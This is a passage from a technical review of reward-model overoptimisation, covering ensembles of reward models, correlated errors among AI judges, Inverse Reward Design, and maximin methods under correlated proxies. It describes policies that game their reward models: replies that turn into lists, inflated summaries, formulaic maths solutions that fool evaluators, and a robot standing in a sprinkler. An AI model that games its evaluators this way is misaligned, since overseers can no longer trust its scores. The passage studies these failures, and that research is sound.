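Over-optimisation happens when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as a stand-in. They used it to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on those labels. Each group had five members with the same pretrained network, the same 46,000 prompts and different random seeds. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

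The study compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty did not over-optimise, but the average did when the labels were noisy. Measured by the large model, all three methods beat the typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70 to 75% with noisy ones.

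Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for training language models on a reward, taking the minimum reward across the group or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation. Stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Groups of four did almost as well as groups of five.

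The variance among members helps explain the gain. When the policy trained on the average score, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, so the policy was moving towards answers the members disagreed on. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Coste and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as one member does not overrate the true reward. With such a member, the true reward is never lower than the minimum score, but it can still fall from 5 to 3 while the minimum rises from 0 to 2. The decline they saw in reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that all five models had overrated the answers.

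The design also left out systematic error, the kind of mistake that matters most here. The labels came from the same model that later measured quality. The reversed verdicts favoured no type of answer, and the better answer in any pair still won three times out of four. A group of reward models can average out that sort of noise, but it can't average out the bias of raters who prefer long answers, because they reverse the verdict in the same direction every time.

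### Different pretraining, December 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and varied how much the reward models in a group had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch on general text at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately.

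The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score for the pick was 2.88, up from 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks an average score of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a ninth of the apparent improvement disappeared when the scoring model had the same pretraining, and about a quarter disappeared when it had different pretraining.

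Groups of reward models with different pretraining should then catch more mistakes, and they did. The table gives results for the largest reward models. A win means an even larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the starting policy.

| How the answer was selected | Wins, Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Wins, assistant replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
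| Five fine-tuning seeds, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum did worse than the average in every pair except with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where it was slightly ahead (72.7% against 72.1% when the models had different pretraining). Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem at that size, which fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were even smaller.

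### Failures that survived in every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies picked up during reinforcement learning and that the groups failed to prevent. They found five:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred them or not. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for the group and for three of its members used alone.
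- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none close to the length that training produced.
- Reddit summaries also copied more, and the longest passage taken from the post doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

Of these examples, the news summaries are the closest to the care home. Their reward models learned only to judge whether a summary follows from its source, not whether it is informative. A short, vague summary has fewer ways to be wrong, so every model in the group rewarded summaries of that kind, and different pretraining made little difference to the results on this task.

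The cause of the lists was less obvious, since raters showed no measurable preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that groups of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but are overconfident far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. If so, the members can share a mistake that is not in the feedback.

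They tracked these habits in groups scored by their average. Taking the minimum instead would not help if every member rewards a feature. It might have helped with the lists, because only three of the five members pushed a policy to 50%, but they did not report that test. Their evidence that the habits are harmful is also indirect, and is mainly how far the answers had moved from anything in the preference data. They did not ask people to rate the final answers.

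### Four evaluators and a late collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) reports training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, which never saw those answers, would say "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Even when the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training on the true answers achieved.

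With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or stating that no other conclusion was logical, and the evaluator tended to score them highly.

Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. These came from four different developers, so they had less in common than five seeds of one model. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

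The reward was the average of the four evaluators' log-probabilities of "Yes", which is already quite pessimistic. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and one puts it at 1%, the reward is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 for four evaluators who are all at 50%. One very low score would have reduced the reward a lot, so taking the minimum may not have done much better. Still, the one evaluator that was learning along with the policy was hardly independent, and a direct test of the minimum would be more convincing than this arithmetic.

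Information from outside the group did stop the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They tested this with a single evaluator in a domain with exact answers.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared the older rules again on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained four reward models with different seeds and combined them by average, by minimum and by average minus variance. On comparisons of helpful replies, these groups agreed with the raters 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% of the time, while a single model agreed 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The gain is large, but the individual models are so poor that it is weak evidence about groups of good reward models. Fu and Xue's own method merges several specialised parts into one reward model.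 It generally kept quality higher during reinforcement learning, though quality still declined after a peak.

### How search exploits the shared part

Selecting the best-scoring answer from a larger pool gives errors more chances to win. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on this effect for judges scored by their average. Let $z_a$ be the error of the average score on answer $a$, apart from any constant for the prompt, and suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For a pool of $N$ answers and any $\lambda > 0$,

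$$\mathbb{E}\max_a z_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{a=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_a} \;\le\; \frac{\log N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The first step replaces the largest term by the sum of all the terms, and the second uses the limit on the tails. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log N / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\max_a z_a \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\log N}.$$

The selected answer cannot be overrated by more than the most overrated answer in the pool, so the same bound covers it. On average, its quality is below that of the best answer in the pool by at most twice that bound, because the selected answer may be overrated while the best one is underrated.

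If the judges have a shared error $c$ and separate errors $u_j$, all normally distributed, then $v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/K$. The table gives the bound when each judge's total error variance is 1.

| Judges | Share of error variance in common | Bound with 32 answers | Bound with 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 100 | None | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | Nine-tenths | 2.51 | 3.55 |
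| 100 | Nine-tenths | 2.50 | 3.53 |

Using ten times as many judges cuts the bound by more than two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by less than 1% if nine-tenths of the error variance is shared. Squaring the number of answers $N$, from 32 to 1,024, multiplies the bound by only $\sqrt 2$.

The bound on overrating also holds when a group is scored by its minimum, because the lowest score is never above the average. This gives little reassurance, since taking the minimum lowers every answer's score, and selection depends on how far one answer scores above the others.

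In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the average largest error reached at most 79% of its bound, while the loss in quality reached at most 12% of its bound. The bound on quality loss is therefore a poor estimate of the loss that search will cause. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved, whatever those scores were. A policy trained for thousands of steps to score well with four evaluators is unlikely to meet that condition.

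### About one and a half judges out of four

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the average of the real ones. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

Afrin and Shihab measured it for four reward models, two from the DeBERTa family and the others built on Gemma and Mistral. The results were 1.56 and 1.49 for answers from two small language models. With 32 answers per prompt, using four judges instead of one reduced the overrating of the selected answer by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. They treat these changes as descriptive because the comparison changes which models are used as well as how many.

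To remove that problem, they ran every combination of five judges on the same school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. The answers came from SmolLM2-360M, a very small model that solved about 3% of the problems it attempted. The table shows the number of correct selections on 120 test problems, each with 32 answers to choose from.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
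|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

The minimum beat the average by one problem, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (5.8% to 16.7% for the minimum, 5.0% to 15.8% for the average). The minimum did worse than the average on how far the selected answer's score stood above the rest relative to its quality. Averaged over all the combinations, five judges selected a correct answer about 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge (interval 0.3 to 5.8). But all the rules were much further from perfect selection than from each other. With so few correct answers in the pool, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference between the minimum and the average.

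### Judges from different companies

The reward models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Evidence about larger models comes mostly from classification tasks, in which models vote on an answer and no policy trains against them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

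The group's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some items are harder, which makes all the judges make mistakes together, but grouping items by how much the people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap.

Maximin takes a minimum rather than a majority vote, and the nearest equivalent here is to accept an answer only when all nine judges give it. This rule would have rejected two-thirds of the items. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

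Models from different families made errors that were almost as correlated as those of models from the same family, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The three highest correlations were all between families, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy alone closed at most 11% of the gap to independence on any of the four datasets. Also using the correlations between judges helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

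The result held for choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to reward modelling, where the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent judges. It did not depend only on ambiguous items, since the figure was 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli also estimates, treating human annotators as interchangeable, that ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, so people's errors are correlated too, but less strongly.

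Two earlier papers had found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and, according to Kohli, found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of similarity between models and, according to Afrin and Shihab, linked similarity to oversight failures that occur together and to which answers a model prefers as a judge.

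### Why pairwise correlation can mislead

The effective number of judges depends only on correlations between pairs, but the maximin guarantee fails when all the members err at once, and pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and the first two err independently. If the third is wrong when exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, all three are never wrong together. If the third is instead wrong when the other two are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. Every pair of judges is uncorrelated in both cases.

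Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all fail on the same question. No vote or routing rule that returns one of the models' answers can be right on such a question. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. For 17 models on open-ended mathematics, the same kind of prediction was too low by a factor of about 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). On programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code, the joint failure rate was 7.9%.

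This does not directly give the rate at which a group of reward models would overrate an answer, because the models were answering questions, and a model that can't find the right answer may still recognise it. The comparison does show that a designer who estimates the risk of a shared mistake from pairwise correlations will probably underestimate it, and Chen found that the gap grows with the number of models.

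### Learned judges as the truth

Several of these measurements use a learned judge as a proxy for true quality, and the judge's own errors can bias the result in either direction.

If a reference judge makes independent errors, they look like mistakes shared by the judges being tested and lower the apparent number of effective judges. For example, if four judges and the reference all have independent errors of variance 1, then each judge's error measured against the reference has variance 2, and any two judges' measured errors have a covariance of 1. The correlation appears to be 0.5, and the effective number comes out at 1.6 instead of 4. Afrin and Shihab found a similar number, 1.5, for their four reward models, using a held-out reward model as the reference. Their result could therefore come from shared mistakes, a poor reference, or both. Kohli's comparison with 100 human answers per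 item avoids most of this problem, although on contested items the majority answer is only the most common opinion.

The measurement misses any mistake that the reference judge shares with the group. Fu and Xue's reference was a larger model trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated. So was the one Eisenstein and colleagues used for their win rates, which agreed with human raters on only 71.5% of the assistant replies. They suspected it was too generous, so they repeated part of the test with PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on the preference data. PaLM-2's ratings showed more cases in reinforcement learning where further training made the answers worse.

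## Widening the set until it covers the missing value

A designer who suspects that a group of reward models shares a mistake can try to enlarge the candidate set until it includes a reward function without that mistake. Whether this works depends on how the designer enlarges it.

### A larger radius or a richer family

A larger radius adds reward functions further from the best estimate but of the same kind, while a richer family adds new kinds.

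When raters favoured long answers, a larger radius would have been enough, because the family contained every possible reward difference between the two answers. At 30 standard errors, the interval reached the true difference. In the care home, no radius helps, because the designer's candidates give company no weight at any value of $w$.

Suppose five of ten trained reward models score an answer at 1.9 and the other five at 2.1, but the answer is really worth −1. An adversary limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence can only shift weight among the ten models. No weighted average of their scores is below 1.9, so allowing a larger divergence can't bring the score down to −1.

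Subtracting a multiple of the variance can push a reward below the lowest score, but it penalises disagreement, and these models' scores hardly differ. The designer would have to set $\beta$ to about 0.002 to bring this answer down to −1. The earlier answer that eight models scored at 2 and two at −2 would then get about −767. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the group's scores can justify a reward below the lowest of them.

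### Free weights on named features

The simplest way to widen the set is to include a term for everything the designer can name and leave the weights uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how uncertain the robot should be about each weight. In their setup, a designer writes a proxy reward by hand and checks that it produces good behaviour in a training environment. The robot treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, and this evidence may not cover situations the designer never considered.

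The reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. A designer whose true weights are $w^*$ chooses proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big),$$

where the expectation is over the routes that the proxy leads the robot to take, and $\beta$ now measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over $w^*$.

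Suppose the training map has grass and dirt but no lava. The lava feature is then zero on every route, so the lava weight drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, however good the designer is. The robot samples several sets of weights from the posterior and takes the maximin route. Some samples give lava a very low weight, so the robot avoids it.

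Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps in which 5% of the squares were lava, and counted how often a route crossed any. A robot that inferred weights in this way crossed lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. In a harder test, the reward had no lava feature. Instead, each square had 50 numerical readings whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. The robot still avoided lava, because weights that would implicitly penalise lava's readings were as likely as the fitted ones. When the designer first classified each square as grass, dirt or target and based the reward on that classification, every method did much worse, and some lava squares were classified as target.

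The family of reward functions doesn't need a feature called "lava", but its features must take different values for lava than for other terrain. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the family must also contain the true reward function, at least approximately. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would be close to the true reward.

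### Company with a small weight

In the care home, suppose the designer suspects that company matters but doesn't know how much. To keep the calculation short, fix nursing and cleaning at equal weights and let the candidates be

$$r_v = (1-v)\,\frac{\sqrt a + \sqrt b}{2} + v\sqrt c, \qquad 0 \le v \le \varepsilon.$$

At $v = 1/3$ this is one-third of the true score $\sqrt a + \sqrt b + \sqrt c$, so the set contains the true reward function, up to scale, once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3.

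For any amount of company, splitting the remaining time equally gives the highest score, so $a = b$. As long as residents get less company than nursing, the lowest score is at $v = \varepsilon$. Moving a small amount of time $t$ from company to the other two tasks changes that score by

$$t\left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{4\sqrt a} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt c}\right],$$

which is zero when $\sqrt c = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt a$. Together with $2a + c = 12$, this fixes the schedule.

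| Largest weight on company ($\varepsilon$) | Nursing and cleaning, hours each | Company, hours | Worst-case value | One-third of true score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 2.45 | 1.63 | 4.90 |
| 0.1 | 5.86 | 0.29 | 2.23 | 1.79 | 5.38 |
| 0.2 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 1.92 | 5.77 |
| 1/3 or more | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The true score improves well before the set contains the true reward function. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the policy recovers 0.48 of the 1.10 points it had lost. But the guarantee remains false until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3, because until then the worst-case value is higher than one-third of the true score, which measures the same quantity on the same scale. A designer who sees the worst-case value fall from 2.45 to 2.23 might think widening the set had made things worse.

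A small weight matters most when the possible loss is unlimited, as in the logarithmic version of the example. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the maximin schedule in that version keeps about seven minutes of company and the true score is 1.44. With square roots and the same $\varepsilon$, the schedule keeps only nine seconds, because losing all company lowers the score by a limited amount.

### What an omission tells the robot

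The inference from the proxy can also remove the missing value from the set. The weight on lava stayed uncertain because the training map had no lava. But if the designer had tested the care-home proxy in a home where the schedule did determine how much company residents got, and had still forgotten about company, the inference could rule out the reward functions that value it.

A designer can choose between two proxies. The one that includes company leads to the schedule (4, 4, 4), and the one that omits it leads to (6, 6, 0). The first schedule is worth 6.00 if company matters and 4.00 if it is worthless, while the second is worth 4.90 either way. With $\beta$ = 5, a designer who cares about company would omit it from the proxy 0.4% of the time, and one who doesn't would omit it 98.9% of the time. The omission therefore multiplies the odds that company is worthless by about 244.

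If volunteers had provided all the company in the training home, both proxies would have been equally good there, and the omission would not have been evidence that the designer was indifferent to company. The method handles values that were not at stake during testing, but if the designer forgets a value that was at stake, it treats the omission as evidence of indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leave systematic errors to future work.

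### Good changes that the policy refuses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If the designer doesn't know whether an unfamiliar thing is good or bad, some candidate reward functions give it a negative weight, and those candidates determine the worst case.

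In the care home example, suppose $v$ ranges from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and every score is measured as a change from the current schedule, (4, 4, 4). If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, the maximin policy still takes time away from company, as in the table. At 1/3, it keeps the current schedule, because the set then contains a reward function equal to one-third of the true score, and no schedule scores higher than (4, 4, 4) under that function.

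Keeping the current schedule is the right choice here only because it is already the best one. If the home instead starts at (5.5, 5.5, 1), with a true score of 5.69, the policy also stays there once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.18. It can't give residents more company, because under the candidate with $v$ = 0 company has no value and the change would be a loss.

A volunteer now offers an extra hour of company, and the paid schedule stays at (4, 4, 4). The score changes by $v(\sqrt5 - 2)$, or about $0.24v$, which is negative whenever $v$ is. Because the set includes negative weights, the policy turns the volunteer down. It could accept only if the designer knew that company isn't harmful and ruled out negative weights, which would make the worst-case change zero.

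The choice of zero point also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the one that worked best was the average of the features the robot would have met in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. They think the right choice will depend on the situation.

*Inverse Reward Design* compared finding the worst weights once for a whole route with finding them separately at each step. The per-step method was much more robust in the paper's tests. It needs only one sample that gives lava a low weight, whereas the whole-route method needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low weight.

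### Every reward that correlates with a proxy

The next family requires no list of features. *Correlated Proxies* observes that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. It therefore calls a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a reference policy visits. Outside those situations and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

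Liu, Sun and Zheng's candidate set contains every reward function with correlation $r$, so it widens as $r$ shrinks. They use Lagrange multipliers to derive the bound given earlier, but a decomposition gives it more quickly.

Let $p(x)$ be the proxy reward for situation and action $x$, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Scale the candidates in the same way. Every candidate then has the form

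$$R(x) = r\,p(x) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;u(x),$$

where $u$ has average 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with $p$. The function $u$ is the part of people's values that the proxy misses.

Let $L(x)$ be how many times as often the new policy visits $x$ as the reference policy does, and let $P$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. Split $L$ into

$$L(x) = 1 + P\,p(x) + w(x),$$

where $w$ averages zero and has no correlation with $p$. The average of $w^2$ under the reference policy is $\chi^2 - P^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the measure of difference between the two policies from the earlier formula. The new policy's average reward is the reference policy's average of $L R$, which works out as $rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the average of $w u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $wu$ is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$, and an adversary reaches this by choosing $u$ proportional to $-w$.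 The worst-case value is therefore, as stated earlier,

$$r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

The new policy can move towards high proxy rewards without penalty if it does so exactly in proportion to $p$, because $w$ is then zero. Any other departure exposes it to whatever the proxy misses.

Take three options that the reference policy chooses equally often, with proxy scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Only two reward functions have the required average, standard deviation and correlation. For $r$ = 0.5 they are:

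| Option | Proxy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| C | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

Always choosing A guarantees nothing, because A is worth 0 under candidate 2. The maximin policy chooses A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time and C never, which gives 0.41 under both candidates. This policy stays the same for every $r$ up to 0.87 and guarantees $0.82r$. Above 0.87, the proxy is reliable enough that the policy always chooses A.

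If there is also an option D that the reference policy never takes, the average, standard deviation and correlation put no limit on how bad D could be, because they only describe what the reference policy does. The maximin policy therefore never takes D, however high its proxy score. Even if the reference policy took D once in 1,000 times and D had an average proxy score, D's reward could be 27 standard deviations below average at $r$ = 0.5.

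This protects the care home's residents. Staff there have always split their time equally, so the rule never selects (6, 6, 0). But it also rejects every other unequal schedule, including any that would be better. Here, omitting a value does no harm only as long as the policy keeps to things people have done before.

### Two guarantees from the same correlation

*Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation differently. Its algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The true reward improves by at least

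$$\frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations, if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. In the earlier example with $r$ = 0.6, $P$ = 1 and $\chi^2$ = 1, this is 0.33, where the maximin formula gave 0.6. Both bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, namely when $P$ is positive and $P^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. Maximin therefore gives a tighter figure without certifying improvement in any new case.

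The $\chi^2$ penalty measures differences in the situations that policies reach, whereas chatbot training usually penalises only differences in the actions they choose. The two penalties are equivalent for single replies, but over many steps small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, and glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

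### Choosing the correlation

Nobody can calculate $r$ without the true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled method for choosing it. They trained a policy for each of several values of $r$ and report keeping the one with the best worst-case value. The resulting $r$ was 0.3 for traffic control, 0.7 for a pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes treatment, and 0.4 for both a tomato-watering robot and a chatbot.

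The rule is questionable because changing $r$ also changes the set over which the worst case is taken. A larger $r$ removes candidates, which usually raises the worst-case value of any given policy. The tomato results also don't follow the stated rule. The worst-case value was −0.72 at $r$ = 0.2 and −1.37 at the chosen 0.4. However, the policy at 0.4 spent much less time in situations that the reference policy never visited, and the worst-case values don't reflect this.

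Liu, Sun and Zheng also suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of cases with known true rewards. If 100 such cases had a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.46 to 0.71. The bound rises with $r$ when $P$ is positive, so a designer could use the lower end and the bound would still hold if the real correlation were higher. But if the people who label the cases also overlook company, the estimate measures how well the proxy matches their mistaken labels.

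### Five tasks

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with ORPO on five tasks in which the proxy reward is known to be misleading. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed when the real aim is shorter commutes. In the tomato task, it rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. For the chatbot, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion serves as the true reward.

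| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: maximin | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

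Maximin had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks. Its true reward was higher than the reference policy's in every task but lower than ORPO's in three. A group of reward models, tested only on the chatbot, reached 16.12, a smaller gain than maximin's or ORPO's.

Training did not solve the maximin problem, which is easy to miss in the comparison with ORPO. Under the paper's scaling, the reference policy scores exactly zero under every candidate, so a true maximin policy could never have a negative worst-case value. All five worst-case values are negative, and the one for the traffic task is −268 standard deviations. Copying the reference policy would have given a better guarantee.

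A likely cause is that $L$, the ratio of visits, is hard to estimate. Liu, Sun and Zheng estimate it with a second neural network, and found that training this network more thoroughly improved ORPO's worst case in all four tasks where they tried it. Even so, the network never flagged a situation as new in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, and they suspect it may miss rare events.

The same difficulty makes wide sets work poorly in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng report the full range of $r$ for four tasks, and at $r$ = 0.1 the maximin policies had lower true rewards than the reference policy in all four. In the traffic task the true reward was −1,428, and the tomato robot earned 0.13 against the reference policy's 5.96. In theory, an exact solution would do no worse than the reference policy if the real correlation is at least 0.1. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the poor results at low $r$ to excessive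 caution and recommend starting with a moderate value.

### An unseen feature in the pandemic

In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu, Sun and Zheng ran the version restricted to weighted sums of the proxy's features, with only non-negative weights allowed. The table gives the worst case with the training features and with the features in the true reward.

| Task | Version | Worst case, training features | Worst case, true features |
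|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Restricted to features | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Traffic | Unrestricted | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pandemic | Restricted to features | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| Pandemic | Unrestricted | −1.11 | −1.11 |

In both tasks the restricted version appeared to improve on the reference policy, but it did not once the reward included the unseen feature. In the pandemic task, the worst candidate put a weight of 0.97 on the political cost, which the proxy had left out, and at most 0.22 on any other feature. The unrestricted version's figures did not change because its policy incurred no political cost.

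Yet the restricted version did better on the true reward in the pandemic, scoring −9.9 against the unrestricted version's −11.0. It gained 5.1 points on the features it included and lost 4.0 on political cost. If the political term had weighed 30% more, the restricted version would have scored lower. Its worst case on the true features was also better, at −0.17 against −1.11. Limiting the family helped here because the missing value mattered only moderately, which nobody could have known from the proxy.

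### A price for leaving the set

Economists have studied decision-makers who suspect that all their models are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider someone with a set $Q$ of probability models, each with some scientific or practical justification. Standard theory assumes that one of them is correct. They drop that assumption and let the decision-maker consider every other probability distribution too, at a price that grows with its distance from $Q$. The value of an action $f$ is

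$$V(f) = \min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \min_{q \in Q} d(p,q)\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the utility of the result and $d$ is the priced distance. A lower price means a greater fear that the models are wrong.

If the penalty is zero inside $Q$ and infinite outside, the formula becomes ordinary maximin over $Q$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore call maximin decision-makers neutral towards misspecification. Such decision-makers are cautious about which of their models is right, but they act as if one of them must be.

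This method applies to rewards if the uncertain state of the world is which values are right. Suppose the care home has two possible states. In the first, only nursing and cleaning count, and a schedule is worth $m = (\sqrt a + \sqrt b)/2$. In the second, only company counts, and the schedule is worth $\sqrt c$. The designer's single model assigns probability 1 to the first state. The adversary can move probability $v$ to the second state, but doing so adds a penalty of $\tau v$ to the schedule's value. The adversary's best choice of $v$ leaves the schedule worth the smaller of $m$ and $\sqrt c + \tau$. The best schedule therefore gives enough company to keep $\sqrt c$ exactly $\tau$ below $m$, if there is enough time for $m$ to reach $\tau$.

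| Price ($\tau$) | Nursing and cleaning, hours each | Company, hours | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.18 | 1.63 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 5.91 | 0.19 | 5.29 |
| 2.45 or more | 6.00 | 0 | 4.90 |

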